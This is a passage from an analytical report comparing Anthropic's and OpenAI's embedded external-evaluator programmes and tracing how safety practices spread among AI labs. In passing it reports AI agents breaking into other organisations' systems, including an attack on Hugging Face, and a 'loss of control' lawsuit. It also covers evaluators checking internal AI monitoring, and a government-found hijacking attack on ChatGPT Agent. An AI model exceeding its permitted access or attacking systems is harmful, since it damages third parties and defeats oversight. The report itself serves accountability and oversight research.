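| Systems | Internal tools about equal to those of risk-assessment teams | Code, data, unfinished models and monitoring systems relevant to agreed claims | Unfinished models, transcripts and monitoring records from the run |
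| Staff | Free to share as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, with agreed models and periods | METR sets priorities within the run OpenAI selected |
| Payment | None; METR uses its own funds | Not stated | None, under METR's general policy |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidentiality, even for evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Not stated |
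| Right to publish | No veto; METR can dispute redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions | Not stated |
| What employees say | No separate rule reported | Publishable only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Not stated |

The two METR columns are the most directly comparable because the evaluator is the same. As Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR's preferences are unlikely to explain the difference, since it had asked for more and had just received more from Anthropic. A shortage of METR staff might explain part of it.

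### Anthropic's programme against Amodei's promise

METR's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised. METR has roughly the same access as the risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic gave up its veto. The excluded categories leave a gap, particularly architecture, because an architectural change could affect whether people can read a model's reasoning. After a few weeks, it is also too early to know whether the arrangement will be permanent, and Anthropic can presumably decline to renew an agreement.

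In September, Anthropic presented its partnership with Accenture as an important step towards its pledge and described embedded evaluators as having access like an employee's. A month later, it said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, Anthropic's best-funded evaluator, therefore had less freedom in October than Amodei's essay had led readers to expect, and his promise depended on six people from METR, a nonprofit.

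In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners who can rely on decades of established procedure. His objection applies equally to Apollo's six people at OpenAI, who will also leave after four months.

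Both teams are still far larger than earlier ones. The summer pilot at OpenAI took six person-weeks, with two researchers working for three weeks. Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months, about 17 times as much.

### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

Critics focused on access to staff and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

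This matters most for problems that nobody has written down. An employee on the approved list may know only about their own work, while the person who noticed a fault in the monitoring may be on another team. An outsider who can read internal messages might find that person, but one given only a list of names has to rely on OpenAI having included them, or know enough to ask for them.

The rule on attestation also limits what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can report this only if it finds the gap in the records or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold records because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess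 AI safety*. In the worst case, readers would learn that some evidence was missing but not that it concerned the monitor.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and the public can later hold OpenAI to a formal statement. Apollo also secured what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on the summer pilot because OpenAI can no longer remove evidence without readers finding out.

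OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak with employees not on the approved list, and that there was a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

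These replies defend the programme as a first step but don't show that it is employee-like. The lack of standards is a weak excuse for the difference between the two labs, because Anthropic had no standards to follow either and METR had published proposed terms a month earlier. Apollo's position also counts against OpenAI. In September, Apollo argued that meaningful external testing required access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted much less and called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

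Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners and valuable subjects. He points out, however, that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker promise, though he hopes he is wrong. Mother Jones is harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of the terms largely agrees with Apollo's and NPR's.

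### Who pays and who chooses

Accenture is a weak point in Anthropic's programme because Anthropic both chose it and pays it. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

Anthropic's own criteria raise the same problem. When Anthropic announced METR's access, it said that outside evaluators of frontier models should be financially and operationally independent of the company. A critical report could damage a wider business relationship that Accenture values, although Accenture could reply that it has annual revenue of about $70 billion and doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. A consulting firm also has more such relationships to protect than a research nonprofit does.

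Anthropic says nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. In the long term it wants the money to come from governments or a shared pool, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports, but for now it is paying Accenture directly. The agreement also lets Accenture work for other developers and Anthropic hire other evaluators. With pooled funding, a lab would no longer pay its evaluator directly, but it could still choose the one it expected to be most lenient. To prevent that, a regulator or an independent body would have to assign evaluators.

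OpenAI chose its assessors too, and in many cases can approve the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI is a poor choice to judge it, though the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Apollo has a milder conflict because it previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming.

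METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment from labs, but relying on such organisations limits how far embedded evaluation can spread, because donations have to cover their staff's salaries. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators needed "a viable business model". Neither lab has yet found one that also keeps evaluators clearly independent.

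### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Amodei appealed to every frontier lab, but the known response from the others has been limited. UA.News' October article *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* names only OpenAI as having promised something similar. Google, Meta and xAI have agreed under the White House Accord to hire an external auditor by the end of December, but an auditor who visits once a year, without being embedded, would satisfy that promise.

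Microsoft did not sign the Accord. Its best-known arrangement for outside testing is still the May agreement with CAISI, as is xAI's. Google and Meta had given METR access to internal models in the spring, but only for a single exercise. Any of the four may also have been negotiating privately. OpenAI took nine weeks to turn a public promise into contracts, so a lab that began in October might have had nothing to announce by early December.

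### Did OpenAI match Anthropic?

OpenAI matched the promise within hours. Altman's post used nearly the same words as Amodei and came before the Accord committed either company to an outside auditor. Its timing and wording are hard to explain without Anthropic's example.

OpenAI's contracts soon gave evaluators much more freedom to publish. In June, OpenAI required approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the summer pilot it could make redactions that the evaluators were not free to disclose. By November, it had agreed not to suppress a finding for being unfavourable and to let Apollo explain the effect of redactions, terms similar to those Anthropic had announced a month earlier. But OpenAI still gave its assessors much less access to staff and much less freedom to choose what to examine than Anthropic did, while calling them "embedded", which is what sceptics mean by matching in name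 only.

The evaluators may have done as much as Anthropic to bring about the better publication terms. METR and Redwood said in October that they expected future evaluations to be more transparent than the summer pilot, and METR had published its own terms. An evaluator that works with two labs can tell each what the other accepted. This would be a kind of race to the top, but the pressure would come from evaluators rather than from the recruits and customers Amodei describes. That pressure has limits, since METR settled for weaker terms at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

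Scandal also explains a good deal about the pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to account for models that had broken into other organisations' systems, and both needed credible outsiders to say what had happened. Each therefore had a reason to embed evaluators even if the other had done nothing, which would also explain why the two labs at the centre of the summer's incidents moved first. But scandal alone doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the same arrangement Anthropic had announced that day, when it could have commissioned a one-off inquiry or published more of its own records.

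The most plausible reading is that the incidents made both labs willing to admit outsiders, and that people then judged OpenAI against Anthropic's pledge. The pledge had some effect, because without the phrase "employee-like access", critics would have had much less reason to fault OpenAI's programme, which was generous for 2025.

### What the first reports would have to show

METR published a report in early November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. NPR reported that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies were to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people called for new regulation. The report is encouraging evidence that METR can publish findings with uncomfortable consequences. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would let evaluators publish findings it dislikes, because a company preparing to sell shares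 may not mind the public learning that its AI greatly speeds up its research.

A harder test would be a report that Anthropic's controls had failed or that its account of a risk was wrong. METR has partly met that test. According to Mowshowitz's summary of a METR review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The article may describe the terms announced in November rather than a new restriction. Either way, a conclusion in Apollo's reports such as "we found no attempted subversion" would mean little unless Apollo also disclosed how much of OpenAI's internal use it had been able to search.

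It would help if Apollo reported how many employees it asked to interview and how many OpenAI approved, how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused, and which records OpenAI withheld on each of the permitted grounds. If OpenAI refused one request in forty, the approved list would look like an administrative precaution, but if it refused fifteen in forty, even a favourable report would leave serious doubt. METR could publish similar figures for its redactions at Anthropic, so that readers could compare how the two labs applied their terms.

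The strongest evidence that embedding had changed anything would be a problem that evaluators found during training and the lab fixed before release, with both sides describing what happened. If OpenAI renews Apollo's arrangement after the four months end, with a longer list of staff and fewer limits on scope, its description of the pilot as a first step will look fair, and Altman will appear to be keeping his promise, though late.

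## Imitation or government: what the order of events shows

OpenAI promised embedded evaluators within hours of Anthropic, but other external testing practices spread over months or years. During that time, governments, evaluators and accidents were also pushing the same few companies towards external testing. Political scientists have a similar problem when neighbouring cities pass similar laws. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes convergence, in which policies become more alike, from diffusion, in which one place's choices influence another's. Labs could therefore converge on external testing without influencing each other.

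### Ways a practice can spread

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms:

- **Learning:** a city draws on the experience of earlier adopters.
- **Competition:** a city responds to nearby cities because it competes with them for business.
- **Imitation:** a city copies a larger one, whether or not the policy worked there.
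- **Coercion:** a state government pushes its cities to act.

Amodei's "race to the top" is mainly a theory of competition, since he thinks labs adopt a practice to avoid losing recruits. A rival would also be following Anthropic's example if it copied Anthropic because of its prominence or learned from it that testing was affordable. Coercion best fits government brokering, although officials have mostly relied on requests, deadlines and the prospect of regulation.

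DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become similar. Besides coercion and imitation, they described "normative" pressure, which comes from professions whose members share ideas about how to do things properly. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force making organisations alike, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's view.

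AI safety is a small profession whose members move between labs, evaluators and governments. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team called ARC Evals. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and later joined the US government's testing institute. A practice like external testing could spread through people like him without any lab watching its rivals.

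Accidents and sudden jumps in AI's abilities could also make several labs act at once. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Who moves, and when | Wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Close rivals for staff and customers, soon after the leader | Close to the leader's | The leader's practice, or what recruits and customers want |
| Imitation | Less prominent labs, soon after a prominent one | The leader's terms, perhaps with less substance | "Best practice" |
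| Learning | Any lab, once earlier adopters have results | Adapted to what worked | Problems that testing found |
| Government pressure | Every company that officials approach, close to a summit or deadline | The official text's | An official commitment |
| Evaluators and the profession | Labs that work with the same evaluators, in any order | The evaluators' technical terms | The need for outside expertise |
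| A common shock | The labs most exposed to an incident, at about the same time | Each lab's own | The incident |

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* found that imitation among cities was shorter-lived than the other mechanisms by which policies spread. If labs behave like cities, a company that adopts a practice years after the leader is probably doing so for some reason other than imitation.

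### The dates

| Date | Event | Explanations it fits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude become public | Evaluators |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments at the White House | Government |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first RSP | Evaluators, and perhaps government |
| Autumn 2023 | The UK asks labs to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit | Government |
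| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework | Competition, government or evaluators |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework days before 16 companies promise one in Seoul | Government or competition |
| August 2024 | The US institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Government |
| By December 2025 | Twelve companies have published frameworks | Government for most of the later ones |
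| July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research test monitoring inside OpenAI | Evaluators |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei pledges embedded evaluators, and Altman promises the same | A common shock, then competition |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Government |
| 14 and 15 October 2026 | METR proposes terms for developers, and Anthropic announces METR's access | Evaluators, and Anthropic's own pledge |
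| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors | Competition, government, evaluators or the summer's incidents |

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of the first RSP. That is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, which is longer than "a few" suggests.

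OpenAI had other reasons to publish a framework by December 2023. The UK had asked leading labs for their safety policies that autumn, and OpenAI could have got the idea from METR, whose team had already worked with OpenAI on GPT-4. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with introducing the concept in 2023 and describes the first policy, from that September, as a pilot. METR is describing its own influence, so its account deserves the same caution as Anthropic's.

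Governments may have influenced Anthropic too. When Anthropic announced its first RSP, it wrote that its safety standards at the time overlapped significantly with the commitments it had made at the White House two months earlier. The RSP went much further in planning for more dangerous models, but Anthropic was already taking part in a government initiative when it set an example for other labs.

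Google DeepMind's timing suggests that the Seoul summit mattered, but government pressure alone doesn't explain it. Signatories had until the French summit in February 2025 to publish a framework, and Google DeepMind published about nine months early. It may have wanted something to show in Seoul, or it may have wanted to catch up with two rivals. Both could be true, since a company that has already decided to write a framework can time its publication to a summit.

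Government pressure is a more likely cause of the frameworks that followed than imitation. METR's August 2024 comparison covered three policies, and its December 2025 edition covered 12. Meta and xAI had no framework when they promised one in Seoul. Naver and G42, which do not obviously compete with Anthropic for staff, also published policies. But the pressure had limits. By December 2025, 20 companies had made the Seoul promise, and by METR's count at least eight of them had not kept it.

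The wording of the policies offers another clue. In research on American smoking restrictions, *Policy Diffusion* found that how common the restrictions were in the places a state tends to follow helped predict how people in that state described the issue. AI companies' frameworks also contain phrases that may have come from elsewhere:

- Amazon sets "Critical Capability Thresholds". Google DeepMind's earlier framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", and both Anthropic and OpenAI write of capability thresholds.
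- Microsoft grades dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as OpenAI's first framework.
- Magic plans for "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a term that METR's researchers used in 2023 for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

These similarities suggest that later companies drew on several labs and on METR, not just on Anthropic. But they are weak evidence, because computer security specialists already used the same four levels and the Seoul text asked companies to set thresholds. Cohere's and Nvidia's policies focus more on risks in particular fields than on catastrophes, which looks more like answering an official request in their own way than copying the leader.

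METR probably supplied much of the idea, and Anthropic showed that a frontier lab would publish such a policy. OpenAI moved quickly enough that Anthropic's example may well have influenced it. Governments then did most to spread the practice beyond the leading labs. Google DeepMind could have been responding to any of these influences.

### Testing before release

There is weaker evidence that Anthropic's example spread pre-release testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had early tests done on GPT-4 and Claude without waiting for the White House to act, and neither lab clearly led. The simplest explanation is that the same evaluators worked with both companies.

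Governments then offered their own testing institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company entered voluntary agreements with them because governments have deep expertise in machine learning, national security and measurement. OpenAI also wrote that it was "among the first companies" to do this and that the work was "raising the bar for the wider industry", thereby claiming the role that Anthropic's theory gives to Anthropic.

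OpenAI also gave an example of what it had gained. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to examine ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

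This is good evidence of learning. OpenAI got information that protected its product, so it would have had a reason to continue even if no rival allowed testing and no official asked for it. But the partnership was already more than a year old when OpenAI published this account, so such findings better explain why it continued than why it began.

Bad publicity may have helped prompt OpenAI's early commitment to government testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported in 2024 that Altman had announced early access for the US institute after Jan Leike, a former safety researcher, accused the company of breaking its pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety work. In the same announcement, Altman repeated the pledge and said OpenAI had removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent. He seems to have offered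 government testing partly to restore trust in OpenAI.

OpenAI's general explanation from November 2025 is less revealing. OpenAI wrote that outside assessments help confirm safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. A lab could sincerely give those reasons whether it was following a rival, a government or its own engineers.

The later spread of pre-release testing is most consistent with government influence. The US institute announced its first two agreements together, and the next three came 21 months later. That is a long gap for imitation, if imitation fades as quickly among labs as it did among cities. Competition for staff and customers could still have influenced how thorough the testing was, but the dates offer little evidence that competition started or spread the practice.

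### Embedded evaluators

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should "act as if" the attack had happened to them. By his own account, he was responding first to a shock shared by the labs, although he also hoped to encourage a race to the top.

The best direct evidence that one lab followed another is Altman's reply, reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He mentioned recent discussions inside OpenAI, but according to the post that The Indian Express quotes, these were about pacing the frontier, so they don't show that OpenAI was already planning to promise embedded evaluators.

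But OpenAI had let outsiders do similar work. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research began their exercise inside the company on 21 July. Arranging for outsiders to see internal code takes time, so the planning may have started before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. If so, evaluators had persuaded OpenAI to try a limited version of the practice before either the scandal or Anthropic's pledge.

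By November, OpenAI was giving a different reason. It wrote that its agreements with the four assessors "also support our commitments under the White House Accord", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but the word "also" suggests that the Accord was one reason among several.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the September pledge and the Accord when introducing METR's access, but the Accord cannot have caused a pledge that Anthropic made 17 days earlier. Altman's promise also came before the Accord, so OpenAI's reference to the Accord doesn't prove that the government was responsible either. A company can cite an official commitment simply because its work happens to satisfy it.

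The Accord may still have influenced what OpenAI eventually agreed to. Because this official standard was easier to meet than Altman's promise, OpenAI could present a narrower programme as keeping its commitment, which is close to what Mowshowitz suspects. If that happened, the Accord let OpenAI do less than Anthropic's example had led it to promise.

OpenAI also faced legal pressure. ITPro reported that California sued the company in the same week as the November announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit cannot have caused the agreements, because OpenAI had been finalising them since October, but a company facing such incidents could have expected lawsuits well before one arrived.

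METR's influence on the terms is easier to trace. The terms it proposed on 14 October were for developers in general, not just Anthropic, as CNA reported. OpenAI's November announcement described a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, and linked that description to a proposal METR had also published on 14 October. At least part of OpenAI's programme therefore started from a METR proposal. METR was negotiating with both labs that autumn, which could have made their terms more alike even if neither lab had looked at the other's.

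Anthropic may have influenced the Accord as well. Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own. Mowshowitz reports in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* that before the signing, President Trump had invited Amodei to a private dinner. But Trump reportedly planned to use the dinner to argue against slowing down, and Mowshowitz's account doesn't mention any discussion of evaluators. The order of events is compatible with officials borrowing Amodei's idea, but confirming that would require seeing the Accord's drafts.

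The summer's incidents best explain why both companies acted in September, and Anthropic's pledge best explains what Altman promised. METR and the Accord influenced the agreements that followed at least as much as the pledge did. Embedded evaluation is therefore the clearest case of one lab influencing another, though the influence was mainly on what OpenAI promised.

### Why timing alone cannot prove cause

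A lab that publishes after a rival may have started work earlier, since writing a safety framework or negotiating access takes months and the public usually sees only the date when the work ended. A lab can also act before a government's deadline because it knows the deadline is coming, so a government can influence companies before it publishes anything.

Timing is good evidence of a cause only if it would have been unlikely without that cause. Suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of publishing a framework within three months of Anthropic if it was responding to the RSP, and a 50% chance if it was responding only to METR and the UK. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of the first from 50% to only about 62%. These numbers are illustrative, but there were so many reasons to publish a framework in late 2023 that the date is weak evidence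 that OpenAI was responding to the RSP.

By contrast, there might have been a 50% chance that Altman would promise the same access on the same day if he was responding to Amodei, but a 2% chance if he was responding only to the summer's incidents. The same reasoning then raises the probability that he was responding to Amodei from 50% to about 96%. Most of the increase comes from the date and wording together, since a vague statement about safety that day would have been much less surprising.

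Shipan and Volden could separate the mechanisms statistically because they had data on 25 years of decisions by hundreds of cities. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and each summit or scandal affected most of them at once. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, or from cases where the explanations predict different things.

For frameworks, the most useful internal record would be the date and author of the first draft. If OpenAI's staff began a draft in August 2023, it could not have been a response to the September RSP. An October memo with a request for "our version" would be strong evidence that OpenAI was responding to the RSP. For Amodei's hiring story, rivals' recruiters could check their notes on why candidates turned them down. If he is right, candidates should have cited a practice, without prompting from him, before the rivals' managers began discussing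 it.

Researchers could also look for a practice that Anthropic adopted without encouragement from governments or evaluators and without a recent scandal. If close rivals copied it within months and more distant companies did not, competition would be the best explanation. External testing is a poor candidate because evaluators want it to spread and officials keep asking for it.

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause may be a better test of whether labs imitate each other or respond to governments. Gilardi points out that researchers can study how policies end in the same way they study how policies spread. In December 2025, METR counted eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic weakened its version two months later. If labs mainly follow the leader, Anthropic's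 closest rivals should be the first of the other seven to weaken theirs. If governments keep these conditions in place, companies should instead change them when laws or official commitments change. Because companies publish and date new versions of their policies, outsiders can check the order of events.
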